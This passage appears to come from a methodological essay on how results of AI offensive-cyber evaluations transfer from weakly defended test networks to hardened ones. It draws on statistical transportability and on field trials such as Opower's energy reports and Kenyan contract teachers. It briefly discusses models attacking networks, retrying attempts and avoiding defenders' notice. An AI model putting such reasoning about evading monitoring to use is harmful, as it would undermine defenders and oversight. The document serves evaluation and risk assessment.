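Monotonicity also supports the "rule-out" argument, in which failure on easy targets implies failure on hard ones. Evaluators like this argument because they can make it without testing on hardened targets. If a model compromised only 2% of patched networks that had no monitoring, it should compromise at most 2% of similar networks that have it.

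Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is a recent example. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and modify it. Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive cyber skills, gave it private challenges. Beam's average success rate on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60% depending on the category, but it completed none of the scenarios that required a whole attack. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks and that, in its tested form, it did not materially change the threat landscape. Reflection rated the cyber risk as Limited, partly because comparable open-weight models were available, a reason that does not depend on the rule-out argument.

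Reflection also ran 50 of Irregular's challenges itself. It acknowledges that these did not include operations against hardened real-world targets, and describes strong performance on them as "necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world offensive uplift". The rule-out argument depends on strong performance being necessary, because if a dangerous model must do well on such challenges, a model that does badly is not dangerous.

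OpenAI uses the same premise. According to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a model must excel on three kinds of cyber test to count as High, but excelling on all three is not sufficient. OpenAI bases this requirement on its finding that past cyber incidents that caused severe harm each required skill at finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. Yet it treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High after the model failed three of thirteen cyber range scenarios, because the model's results closely matched those of one already labeled High. OpenAI had also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence, because it could not rule out that the model reached the threshold.

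Testers can also rule out a capability by using hardened targets directly. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, below Critical partly because of tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own "under the conditions tested". This argument doesn't need monotonicity, since the targets were already hard, but it still assumes that the testers elicited the model's best performance.

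### Weak elicitation and small budgets

Weak elicitation, which means failing to get the best out of a model, is probably the most serious problem for attempts to rule out a danger. Under monotonicity, the success rate on hardened targets is no higher than the rate on soft ones, so to rule out a danger an evaluator needs an upper limit on the soft-target rate. But OpenAI acknowledges that tests give only a lower limit.

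In the invented example, suppose better tools would have raised the model's success rate against patched, unmonitored networks from 40% to 60%. The ceiling for the hardened population would then rise from 42% to 61%, even if nothing else changed.

Reflection ran its own tests with a general-purpose harness (the software that lets a model issue commands and see the results) that it had not tuned for cyber tasks. It expects that a better harness would raise Beam's scores, but argues that the drop from medium to hard challenges is too large for this to change the overall conclusion. That may be right, but the drop was measured with the same harness, and a poor harness could be the reason the model fails at long tasks.

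The most thorough answer to weak elicitation is to train the model for the dangerous task and test it again. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, trained the open-weight model gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges to make it as capable as possible at cyberattack. It still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model rated below High. This is much better evidence than a failure under ordinary prompting, but it depends on o3's rating being correct and on the two models ranking the same way against hardened targets as they did in the tests. This kind of test is particularly relevant for an open-weight model such as Beam, because criminals can fine-tune the model too, and Irregular's conclusion covered only Beam as tested.

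What a failed test shows also depends on how many commands and attempts it allowed. Reflection allowed at most 1,000 commands per challenge, but a criminal could allow more and could also retry. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts will probably fail all ten attempts in a test, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Even with no successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Retrying carries little risk on a network that nobody is watching, but on a monitored one, each failed attempt may alert the defenders. The number of attempts to allow for when ruling out a capability therefore depends on the target.

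Rule-outs can also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the leading models' success rate on the hardest private tasks stays near zero until mid-2025, then rises to roughly 60% by late autumn. New models account for part of such gains, but Irregular also credits better scaffolding (the tools and software around the model), which people can add after a model has been tested and released.

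### Targets that are hard for people but not for models

The rule-out argument also assumes that evaluators know which targets are easier. Their rankings usually reflect how hard targets are for human attackers, and the order may be different for a model.

In Reflection's run, Beam solved only 9 of the 14 easy challenges but the second-highest number of hard ones. Most other models solved nearly all the easy challenges, so ranking the models by those results would have badly underestimated Beam. GPT-5.5 Instant failed one of OpenAI's basic range scenarios in all 16 trials but passed an expanded version with more steps. The difference could be luck, since OpenAI counts one success in 16 trials as a pass, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 16 trials 44% of the time. Either way, an evaluator who ran only the basic scenario and concluded that the model couldn't pass the harder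 one would have been wrong.

Some defences work mainly because getting past them takes people so much time and effort. For example, a company may depend on undocumented software that an intruder would need weeks to understand. Irregular warns that defences that depend on attackers lacking time, skill or resources may become less reliable, and notes that AI has made it easier to work out how unfamiliar software functions. Such a company might be fairly easy for a model to attack even if it is hard for a criminal gang.

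OpenAI's list of three necessary skills has the same weakness, because it comes from past incidents. Consistency matters a lot to a small team that can attempt only a few attacks, but it may matter less to someone who can run thousands of copies of a model and needs only a few to succeed, at least if failures have no consequences.

The mismatch can also help defenders. Irregular found that the models of late 2025 were good at individual technical steps but poor at maintaining a coherent plan, so long chains of steps were an effective barrier. But by April 2026, Mythos Preview had completed the long chain of steps in AISI's simulated company network.

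### Extrapolating along a curve

Monotonicity gives only a ceiling. To get an actual estimate, an evaluator can give each target a difficulty score, fit a curve to the success rates on the tested targets, and extend it to harder ones. Degtiar and Rose note that modelling assumptions of this general kind can replace overlap. A common choice is the logistic curve,

$$P(y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\,d)}},$$

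where $d$ is the difficulty, $a$ sets how capable the model is and $b$ sets how quickly its success falls. Along this curve, each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor.

In the invented example, the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of curve. Patching counts as one step in difficulty. The tester has only two results, 80% before patching and 40% after, and all the curves below fit both exactly.

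| Assumed pattern | Patched and monitored | Hardened population |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls by 40 points per step | 0% | 14% |
| Logistic, monitoring counts as two steps | 2% | 15% |
| Logistic, monitoring counts as one step | 10% | 21% |
| Success halves with each step | 20% | 28% |
| Logistic, monitoring counts as half a step | 21% | 29% |

The third row gives 10%, the rate from the original example, only because monitoring is counted there as exactly as much of an obstacle as patching. Nothing in the tests supports that assumption. Testing more kinds of unmonitored network would help the evaluator choose between the shapes, but would not show how many steps monitoring is worth.

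Evaluators can avoid inventing a score by using task length, the time a skilled person would need. AISI, for example, estimates 20 hours for its company network. Length is easy to understand and puts very different tasks on one scale. But extrapolating from it assumes that tasks of equal length are equally hard for the model, whatever makes them long. A security team might delay a careful human intruder by only a few hours but completely stop an easily detected model.

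Detection also adds a way to fail that the curve doesn't include. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, each step has a 5% chance of being noticed, and defenders stop every attack they notice. Then only 21% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked succeed. Tests on unmonitored networks provide no information about how likely each step is to be noticed.

Difficulty ratings have a similar limitation. Irregular's hard tasks require work such as combining several vulnerabilities or analysing an undocumented protocol, but a hard rating doesn't mean that the target is defended. A curve through the easy, medium and hard tiers is probably a decent guide to even harder technical problems, but it isn't a guide to defended networks.

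### Choosing a scale

Sometimes a developer has tested one model on both soft and hardened targets and another only on soft ones. Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of soft targets and 20% of hardened ones, while model B succeeds on 40% of soft ones. There are several ways to interpret the natural-seeming assumption that hardening affects B as much as it affected A.

| What stays the same | Effect on A | Prediction for B |
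|---|---|---|
| Ratio of success rates | Divided by 4 | 10% |
| Ratio of odds | Odds fall from 4 to 1/4, a factor of 16 | 4% |
| Difference in success rates | 60 points lower | −20% |

The last prediction is impossible, so the effect can't be a constant difference here. The other two predictions are possible, but one is two and a half times the other. Anyone who uses the logistic curve has chosen a scale, perhaps without noticing, because the curve assumes a constant odds ratio for each step in difficulty.

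Medical researchers have the same problem when they apply a trial's result to patients whose risk differs from the participants'. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, revive a 1958 proposal by the biostatistician Mindel Sheps. She recommended using the ratio of the probabilities of the bad outcome when a treatment lowers its risk, and the ratio of the probabilities of avoiding it when a treatment raises its risk. Hardening lowers the risk of a successful attack, so by her rule the ratio of success rates applies, which gives a prediction of 10% for B.

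The case for this rule is an argument about mechanisms. Suppose an attack succeeds on a hardened target only if it would have worked on a soft one and the extra defences don't block it. If blocking is independent of whether the attack would have worked, then

$$P(\text{success on hardened}) = P(\text{success on soft}) \times P(\text{not blocked}).$$

Model A's results imply that 25% of its attacks escape blocking. If model B's attacks have the same chance of being blocked, B's 40% falls to 10%. The argument also requires monotonicity and the independence of blocking, which Huitfeldt and colleagues call strong assumptions that need support from background knowledge.

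These assumptions are easier to believe for some defences than for others. If the defence is an automatic nightly reset that wipes out attacks at random, it should block A and B equally. If it is a team looking for suspicious activity, its chance of blocking a model depends on how noisy that model is. A model that is better at breaking into soft targets may well be better at avoiding notice too, in which case the true figure for B is below 10%. But B could also be quieter than A despite being less skilled.

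Huitfeldt and colleagues also prove that this kind of reasoning can't justify a constant odds ratio. If two groups share the factors that determine how individuals respond to a treatment, their odds ratios will generally differ unless their baseline risks are equal or the treatment does nothing. They caution against overgeneralizing from this result. A logistic curve may still fit data well, but an evaluator who relies on one needs evidence that it fits, because knowing how the defence works is not a reason to expect it to.

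### Can knowledge of mechanisms justify a scale?

The argument over scales began as a criticism of selection diagrams. In the blog post *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (2019), Huitfeldt accepted that Pearl and Bareinboim's framework was mathematically valid but wrote that it "throws the baby out with the bathwater". Suppose a trial finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease in men. Huitfeldt argued that to apply this result to women, users of the framework would have to measure every cause of heart disease that differs between the sexes, when it would be far easier to transfer the size of the effect, which here is zero.

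His main illustration was Russian roulette. In an imaginary Russian trial, 1% of people who don't play die within a year, compared with 18% of those who do. In Norway, 0.5% of people die in a normal year. If everyone there played once, 9% would die that year assuming a constant risk ratio, or about 17% assuming a constant ratio of survival probabilities. The second answer is clearly better, because the survival ratio of roughly 5/6 is the share of empty chambers in the revolver.

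Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, replied with a version set in American cities. In Los Angeles, 1% of non-players and 17.5% of players die, and New York's normal death rate is 5%. A simple selection diagram has a node pointing at death, which blocks the transfer. But the diagram leaves out something everyone knows, which is that people die either from other causes or from a bullet. Cinelli and Pearl write this as

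$$Y = H \lor (X \land B),$$

where $H$ is death from other causes, $X$ is playing and $B$ is bad luck with the revolver. Only $H$ differs between the cities, and $H$ and $B$ are independent. The Los Angeles results imply that the game kills one in six of those who would otherwise live, so the prediction for New York is $5\% + 95\% \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 20.8\%$.

The two sides therefore agree that knowledge of mechanisms can justify a scale, but they disagree about whether selection diagrams help. Nilsson, Bonander and colleagues (2021), in *A directed acyclic graph for interactions*, point out that standard causal graphs can't show whether an interaction exists on a particular scale, which supports Huitfeldt's complaint about diagrams used on their own. Cinelli and Pearl's reply works because they add an equation. Their method also has the advantage of showing what happens when an assumption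 fails. Without monotonicity, for instance, the roulette trial still implies a death rate between 16.8% and 20.8% in New York. Huitfeldt and colleagues later cited these bounds as a remedy for such cases.

Cinelli and Pearl also tried the method on real trials of vitamin A for children. From a trial in Aceh, Indonesia, and the survival rate of untreated children in West Java, they predicted that 96.7% of treated children in West Java would survive. The actual figure was 96.8%, compared with 95.4% without treatment. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the researchers already knew the outcome. Cinelli and Pearl warn that the reasoning fails where many children die of causes that vitamin A can't affect.

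Applied to models A and B, their method shows what monotonicity contributes. Let $b$ be the probability that hardening turns a failed attack into a successful one. If this probability and the probability of blocking are the same for both models, A's results imply that B's success rate on hardened targets is

$$10\% + 50\% \times b.$$

With monotonicity, $b$ is zero and the answer is 10%. Without it, the answer could be anything up to 60%.

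Results from a third model could test the assumption that hardening affects all the models in the same way. If model C succeeds on 50% of soft targets and 12.5% of hardened ones, its results and A's together imply that $b$ is zero, so the developer doesn't have to assume it. If C succeeds on only 5% of hardened targets, the equations give an impossible probability of −20%. Unless sampling error explains that result, it would prove that hardening affects A and C differently, and the developer would have no good reason to expect B to behave like either of them.

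### How wrong would the assumptions have to be?

An evaluator who can't verify an assumption can still work out how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis, and Cinelli and Pearl suggest it when their assumptions are in doubt.

The manager's hardened population has a success rate of $14\% + 0.70\,q$. If the highest acceptable rate is 25%, $q$ must be less than about 16%. Attacks succeed against 40% of patched networks without monitoring, so monitoring would have to stop at least 61% of the attacks that would otherwise work. The manager can't look up how many it stops, but asking a security team whether it can stop that many is much better than asking "is our network safe?" Patching, which the tester did measure, stopped half of the attacks in the example, so monitoring would have to be somewhat more effective.

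The same calculation can account for weak elicitation. If better tools would raise the model's success rate against patched, unmonitored networks to 60%, monitoring would have to stop 86% of the attacks that would otherwise work. A manager who thought monitoring could comfortably stop 61% might doubt that it could stop 86%, and would then have a reason to pay for better elicitation before relying on the result.

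Sensitivity analysis can also show which assumption deserves the most attention. Suppose the developer of model B needs its success rate on hardened targets to stay below 15%. The predicted rate of 10% would reach that limit if hardening turned one in ten failed attacks into successes, which is hard to believe. It would also reach the limit if the defences blocked 62.5% of B's attacks instead of the 75% they blocked for A. That could easily happen if B sets off slightly fewer alarms than A, so the developer should compare how often each model sets off alarms before examining whether hardening ever helps an attacker.

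## How badly have early trial sites mispredicted later ones?

An evaluator can use sensitivity analysis to work out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a conclusion, but not how wrong such assumptions usually are. To find that out, researchers have to predict the results at new sites from those at old ones, then run the experiment at the new sites too. Economists have done this on a large scale for social programmes, where a site is one setting in which an experiment runs, such as a school or a power company. An unusually detailed record comes from a company that mailed American households letters about their electricity use.

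### The energy reports

The company Opower sent households a two-page Home Energy Report that compared their electricity use with that of their 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size and gave tips for using less. Electricity utilities paid for the programme, and nearly all of them ran it as a randomised trial, because it is easy to leave some households off a mailing list. By February 2013, 58 utilities had started 111 trials covering 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used household-level data from the first ten trials to predict the results of the other 101.

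Conditions were good for the early results to transfer to later sites. The letters were much the same everywhere, and only about 0.6% of recipients opted out in the first year, so the treatment barely varied. The first ten trials covered 508,000 households in several regions of the country. Opower also gave Allcott the average result of every trial, so nobody had filtered out the disappointing ones.

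The letters' effects still varied by site, from a 0.50% cut in electricity use to a 2.63% cut in the first year, a much wider spread than chance could produce. Allcott expressed the effects in percentages rather than kilowatt-hours because percentages varied less. Relative to their average, effects in kilowatt-hours varied 57% more from site to site. An evaluator applying one model's results to another must also choose a scale. One who had tested several models on both soft and hardened targets could choose between risk ratios and odds ratios by checking which varies less across models.

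### What the prediction assumed

Let $Y_i(1)$ be household $i$'s electricity use if it gets the letters and $Y_i(0)$ its use if it doesn't. Let $X_i$ be the household's observed features, and let $D_i = 1$ if it belongs to a site already studied. Randomisation makes the comparison within each site fair, but applying the result elsewhere requires two further assumptions.

External unconfoundedness is the assumption that

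$$D_i \perp \big(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\big) \mid X_i.$$

Under this condition, households with the same observed features respond equally strongly whether or not they live at a site already studied. The condition covers only the size of the response, so it can hold even if households in one city use far more electricity than similar households in another.

External overlap here requires that every kind of household at the new sites also occur at the old ones, which is the same condition as for attack targets.

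How demanding external unconfoundedness is depends on the number of sites. A researcher with one old site and one new one has to assume that similar households respond identically at both, which Allcott considers rarely plausible. With many sites, the differences between them only have to average out. If $\tau_s(x)$ is the average effect at site $s$ on households with features $x$, and $D_s = 1$ marks the sites already studied, the requirement is

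$$E[\tau_s(x) \mid D_s = 1] = E[\tau_s(x) \mid D_s = 0].$$

The average result across trial sites would predict the average at the remaining sites if somebody had picked a large number of trial sites at random. Site selection bias is the error that arises when the trial sites aren't representative of the rest. Even if each trial is accurate for its own site, the average can be wrong for the others. Running more trials reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't remove the bias if the new sites come from the same unrepresentative group.

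### The size of the error

Allcott had data on twelve household features that might affect the response. Four of them clearly did: energy use relative to the neighbours, electric heating, having a pool, and floor area. He adjusted for these in two ways. One, a linear method, assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the effect. The other reweights the households in the early trials so that their average features match those of the later sites.

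| Estimate for the 101 later sites | Effect on electricity use | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 1.26% | |
| First ten sites, unadjusted | 1.67% | 0.41 too high |
| First ten sites, reweighted | 1.66% | 0.41 too high |
| First ten sites, linear adjustment | 1.92% | 0.66 too high |

(The errors for the adjusted estimates come from unrounded figures.)

The early sites overstated the later effect by about a third. Reweighting hardly changed this error, and the linear adjustment increased it to about half, mainly because more homes at the later sites had electric heating, which goes with larger savings. Other differences that the household data didn't capture lowered savings at the later sites by more than this difference raised them. If the programme had gone nationwide, the reweighted prediction would have overstated its first-year savings by $560 million, and the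 linear prediction by $920 million.

The predictions for individual sites were even less useful. Predicted and actual effects were uncorrelated, so a utility manager could not have used the prediction to tell whether their own customers would respond more than average. The difference between predicted and actual effects was statistically significant at 77 of the 101 sites.

Allcott also predicted each of the first ten sites from the other nine. The plain average was off by 0.33 percentage points on average, and the linear adjustment by 0.46. A method that weights households by their estimated probability of belonging to the new site was off by 1.28, because at two sites a handful of households received very large weights. When he dropped the households with extreme probabilities, the error fell to 0.45. The invented network example had the same weakness, since one success in ten tests carried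 70% of the weight.

Adjusting for whichever features were recorded can make a prediction look more careful without making it more accurate. This doesn't mean that adjusting for measured differences is generally harmful. Allcott points out that it might work better or worse elsewhere, and projects that repeated many different experiments at many sites provide broader evidence.

A lack of overlap between households at the early and later sites probably doesn't explain the errors well. Allcott applied a rule of thumb for how far two groups' averages can differ before adjustment becomes unreliable, and all but four of the later sites passed on the two features he could check. But the utilities at 61 of the 101 later sites fell outside the range of the early ones on characteristics such as size, ownership and their customers' politics, and the prediction errors at those sites were larger. For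 networks, this suggests checking overlap among organisations as well as among machines, because two companies may run the same software on the same computers but have very different people looking after them.

### Why the early sites responded more

Utilities with richer, more environmentalist customers tended to adopt the programme sooner. Some of these utilities were in states that required energy saving, and others had managers who cared about it. Richer, more environmentalist customers also responded more strongly to the letters.

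Within a utility, managers often started with the households that used the most electricity. These households had more to cut and looked worse in the comparison with their neighbours. Each time a utility extended the programme to another group of customers, the effect was about 0.09 percentage points smaller than in the previous group. Differences in electricity use accounted for roughly a third of that decline.

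Ownership mattered too. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the programme worked. Their customers saved about half a percentage point less than customers of cooperatives and similar non-profit utilities, after adjustment for other characteristics. Allcott suggests that people may trust investor-owned utilities less and so pay less attention to their letters.

According to a World Bank blog post on an earlier draft of the study, this kind of bias typically arises when somebody deliberately places a pilot where it is likely to succeed. At Opower, however, most of the selection between utilities seems to have been unintentional. The founders talked to 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten, beginning with people they knew. Neither they nor the utilities had much idea how the effects would vary. Starting with heavy users was deliberate but sensible, since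 it saved the most electricity per letter.

The direction of the bias can also change. By 2013, investors owned 74% of the utilities in the programme but only 15% of the others. This made the trials likely to understate the effect elsewhere, while the customers' incomes and politics still made them likely to overstate it. On balance, the trials overstated it. Applying the average effect from all 111 trials nationwide gives first-year savings of $1.80 billion, compared with $1.45 billion after adjusting for the utilities' characteristics.

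Those characteristics explain just under a third of the decline in effects from earlier to later sites. Allcott takes the rest as evidence of selection on things he couldn't observe. Part of it could also be change over time, since the later sites differ in their starting dates as well as their customers, but under either explanation a prediction for the next site would have been wrong.

Similar selection occurs in medicine. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been the better choice for some patients at those hospitals.

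### Is a weaker study of the right site better?

Instead of extrapolating from other sites, researchers can study the site of interest directly, even if they can't run an experiment there. Allcott tried this at the first ten sites, where trials had already shown the true effect to be 1.67%. He ignored the control groups and compared households' electricity use before and after the letters began, correcting for the weather. This gave an effect of 2.92%. Correcting for trends at other utilities in the same state only reduced it to 2.88%.

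For individual sites, these estimates missed by about 1.8 percentage points on average, roughly four or five times as much as most predictions from the other nine sites' trials. Good experiments at other sites were therefore much more informative about a site than a poor study conducted there.

For hardened networks, the equivalent of a poor study in the right place would be an analysis of recorded incidents, with the biases described earlier. The Opower result gives some reason to trust a controlled test on a slightly different network more than that analysis. That reason is weaker when the test network has no defenders, because the utilities resembled one another much more than an undefended network resembles a bank's network.

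Another seemingly easy check, whether data from the old sites predict what happens to untreated people at the new one, may not show how well they predict the treatment's effect. Allcott's predictions of untreated households' electricity use were off by only about 3%, but they were not most accurate at the sites where he best predicted the effect. Electricity use depends heavily on the weather, whereas the response to a letter depends on many other things. Similarly, an evaluator who could predict how often unaided criminals break into hospitals would not have shown how much an AI model would help them.

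### The same contract under two employers

Opower's sites changed while the treatment stayed nearly constant. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) makes almost the reverse comparison, between similar schools where different organisations ran the same programme. The programme gave a school one extra teacher on a short contract, at half or less of an entry-level civil servant's pay. Such teachers make classes smaller, and they have a reason to work hard because the school can replace them. Earlier trials, often run by charities, had found that these contract teachers improved learning.

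The researchers randomly divided 192 government primary schools into three groups of 64. The charity World Vision managed an extra teacher at each school in the first group, the Kenyan government did so in the second, and the third group got no extra teachers. After 17 months, pupils' test scores were about 0.18 standard deviations higher in the schools where World Vision managed the extra teacher than in the schools with no extra teacher. Where the government managed the extra teacher, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

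Schools were randomly assigned to the charity or the government, so the charity can't have done better by picking promising schools. The size of the government's effect is less certain than is usual for a randomized trial, because the government's schools happened to start with higher scores and the estimate is sensitive to adjusting for this. The government also wasn't slow to find teachers, filling the post at some point in 88% of its schools, compared with 86% for the charity.

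The management was different, though. J-PAL's summary of the trial, *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, gives the following figures.

| | Charity | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers present in class | 72.7% | 62.8% |
| Average delay in pay | 2 months | 3 months |
| Schools that had a monitoring visit | 96.1% | 85% |

Delays in pay were significantly linked to worse test results, but the lack of visits was not. The other likely cause was political, though Bold and colleagues describe this explanation as tentative. During the trial the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Teachers in the government's group were more likely to identify with the union and less likely to believe that their contracts depended on how well they worked.

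Kenya's national programme also didn't use the combination that had worked best in the trial. Scores rose most, by 0.4 standard deviations, where teachers got the higher of two salaries and the school's parent committee had been trained to oversee them.

Defences can fail in the same way. Suppose a tester installs a monitoring system on a test network and has specialists run it, while a hospital buys the same system but leaves its alerts unread until morning. A model that fails against the test network might succeed against the hospital. Tests on a purpose-built hardened network can therefore understate the danger to real organisations that run the same defences less well, whereas the usual worry about soft targets is that they overstate it.

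### Setting and selective publication

A result can also shrink because the early evidence was weaker than it looked. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) examined this for nudges, which are small changes, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that influence behaviour without bans or payments. They compared 26 trials from academic journals, covering about half a million people, with 126 trials that two American government teams had run on 23.5 million people. Most of the government trials had never been written up as papers.

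The average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in journals, but by 1.4 points, about a sixth as much, in government trials. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to guess the government figure, the median guess was 4.0 points among academics and 1.95 among people who worked in the teams that run such trials.

Academic trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. The typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, which implies that it had to measure an effect of roughly 4.4 points to reach statistical significance. If the true effect was 1.4 points, such a trial could reach significance only by overstating it about threefold. Overestimates and underestimates would cancel out in the average if every trial were published,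 but DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academic trials without a significant result were only a tenth as likely to be published as trials with one.

After they corrected for this, the academic average fell from 8.7 to 3.9 points, so selective publication accounts for about two thirds of the 7.3-point gap. They also simulated how the government teams' nudges would have looked with the small samples and selective publication of the academic literature, and the apparent effect rose from 1.4 to 3.35 points.

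Differences in the setting and the kind of nudge could explain most of the remaining 2.5 points. More than a quarter of the academic nudges involved meeting people in person, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the government ones, and in-person nudges tended to have large effects. Academic expertise doesn't seem to be the reason, since government trials with academics on the team had an average effect of only about 1 point. The share of the gap due to each cause is a rough estimate, and after correcting for selective publication, the gap between 3.9 and 1.4 points is no longer statistically significant.

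*Scaling Nudges* draws on 123 nudge trials and two large trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. It finds smaller effects among people who were already unlikely to act and in trials that measured outcomes broadly. A broad measure accounts for substitution, such as someone getting the vaccine at one place instead of another. For attacks, the success a model adds corresponds to the broad measure, while its success rate corresponds to a narrow one that ignores substitution.

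Selective publication doesn't explain the other two declines. Allcott had the results of every Opower trial, and the two groups of Kenyan schools belonged to a single study. The effect fell by about a quarter between Opower's early and later sites and by nearly two thirds between the corrected academic nudges and the government ones, and it disappeared in Kenya. These declines vary too much for an evaluator to apply a standard discount to results from soft targets.

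Selective publication could also distort reports of AI attacks. If many testers each made ten attempts with a model that succeeds 10% of the time, and published only if at least three attempts succeeded, every published success rate would be 30% or higher. The best protection is to report every test. AISI published the failure of Mythos Preview on its industrial range alongside the success on its company network, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had not produced a complete browser exploit. A firm that sells security products, or a researcher with one striking break-in to announce, has less reason to describe the targets the model failed to break into.

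### From utilities to test networks

Starting with weakly defended targets is a bit like Opower starting with the households that used the most electricity. Such targets are easy to set up, and evaluators don't need a bank's permission to let an AI model attack it. They also give more informative scores, because scores on a target that no model can beat don't distinguish better models from worse ones. Starting with them is reasonable, but it makes the average result a poor guide to later targets.

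Selection could bias results in the opposite direction once evaluators ask real organisations to take part. A company that volunteers its live network for an attack probably has some confidence in its defences and has staff who can supervise the test. Results from volunteers might therefore understate the danger to other companies, whereas results from undefended test networks overstate it.

The comparison with utilities is limited because testers often build their own targets. This helps in one way, since the tester knows exactly which software and defences a test network has, whereas Allcott could not see most of what made later sites respond less. But a built network is not part of the population of interest, and it may lack the forgotten accounts, half-finished upgrades and everyday traffic that real networks accumulate. A random sample of utilities would have removed the bias in Opower's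 average, but a random sample of test networks would represent only the networks that testers build.

The other important difference is that people can choose how hard a target is. Opower could not make a utility's customers richer or change who owned the utility, so Allcott had to compare places that differed in many ways at once. A tester can attack a network, switch on monitoring and repeat the attack, which directly measures the effect of monitoring on that network. An evaluator who tests only the undefended version misses the chance to measure this. The drawback is that defenders may strengthen their systems after reading the results, so the systems the results were meant to apply to change after the test.

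The size of Opower's error is also a poor guide to the error for hardened targets. The letters reduced electricity use at every site, and the largest effect was only about five times the smallest. An attack, however, can work nearly every time on one network and never on another if a single defence blocks a step it needs. Opower's experience would suggest an error of a third to a half when moving between networks of broadly similar hardness, but the error could be many times larger when moving from an undefended network to a heavily defended one.

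## How much of the gap do measured differences explain?

When Allcott adjusted Opower's early results for household features, the prediction did not improve. Perhaps he had the wrong features, and better records would have helped. An evaluator who has recorded only patching and monitoring might likewise hope to fix a bad prediction by also recording account permissions, network layout and the age of each machine. Whether this would work depends on why results differed between sites.

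### Mix and response

A gap between two sites has two parts. The sites may contain a different mix of units, and units with the same measured features may respond differently. Let $\tau_A(x)$ be the average result at site $A$ for units with measured features $x$, and let $P_A(x)$ be the share of its units that have those features. Then the gap between sites $A$ and $B$ is

$$
\sum_x \tau_B(x)P_B(x) - \sum_x \tau_A(x)P_A(x) = \underbrace{\sum_x \tau_A(x)\,[P_B(x) - P_A(x)]}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_x [\tau_B(x) - \tau_A(x)]\,P_B(x)}_{\text{response}}.
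$$

Statisticians call the mix part covariate shift and the response part conditional shift. Reweighting removes only the mix part.

In the invented network example, attacks succeeded against 66.5% of the tested population, and reweighting predicted 21% for the hardened one. Suppose someone then attacks the hardened networks and finds that every group resists better than the same group did in the tests. Attacks succeed against 60% of unpatched networks instead of 80%, 20% of patched ones instead of 40%, and 2% of those that are also monitored instead of 10%. The overall success rate is 9.4%, which is 57.1 percentage points below the rate in the tests. Differences in mix account for 45.5 of those points, and differences in response account for the other 11.6. The measured features explain 80% of the gap, yet the predicted rate of 21% is more than twice the true rate.

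The split also depends on which population's success rates we use to weight the change in mix. With the hardened population's rates, the mix part would be 37.7 points, or 66% of the gap. The first version, which uses the easy population's rates, is the relevant one for prediction because a tester can calculate its mix part before anyone attacks a hardened network.

Recording more features can help when the response part comes from unrecorded differences between individual machines or people. But some of it comes from features of the site, such as who answers alarms at night, which are the same for every machine there. A tester with only one site can't tell how much staffing matters, however well they record it, because it doesn't vary. They would need to test more sites or deliberately change the staffing at the same one.

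### Job training

In *Is it who you are or where you are?*, Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) measured the part of the gap due to the mix of participants in three large trials of American welfare-to-work programmes. The trials randomly assigned 69,399 people at 59 sites to attend job training or be barred from it. The researchers reweighted the participants at each site to resemble the whole group on 23 characteristics, including past earnings, number of children and schooling. They then checked whether the effects on employment two years later became more similar across sites.

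Reweighting reduced the standard deviation of the effects across sites only slightly, from 6.0 to 5.7 percentage points, excluding variation due to chance. The 23 features therefore explained less than 10% of the variance in effects between sites.

That share is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 3.6 to 8.3 points. If the true value were 3.6, the features would explain 64% of the variance, but if it were 8.3, reweighting would have made the sites less alike. Reweighting also reduced the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision) by about 70%, and one site had an effective sample size of only 18 afterward.

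Even so, reweighting changed which of the three programmes looked least effective. Before it, Florida's did, but afterwards another did. Florida's participants may have been harder to help, in which case a comparison that ignored the mix of participants would have been unfair to its programme.

An earlier study of job training, *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences at other locations* (Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer, 2005), had more encouraging results. It compared four American programmes from the 1980s, starting with people who had been refused training, because the programmes could not have caused differences in their outcomes. Adjusting for past earnings and personal characteristics removed much of the difference between locations among those who had worked recently, but less among those who had not. Predictions for people who received training were about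 as good.

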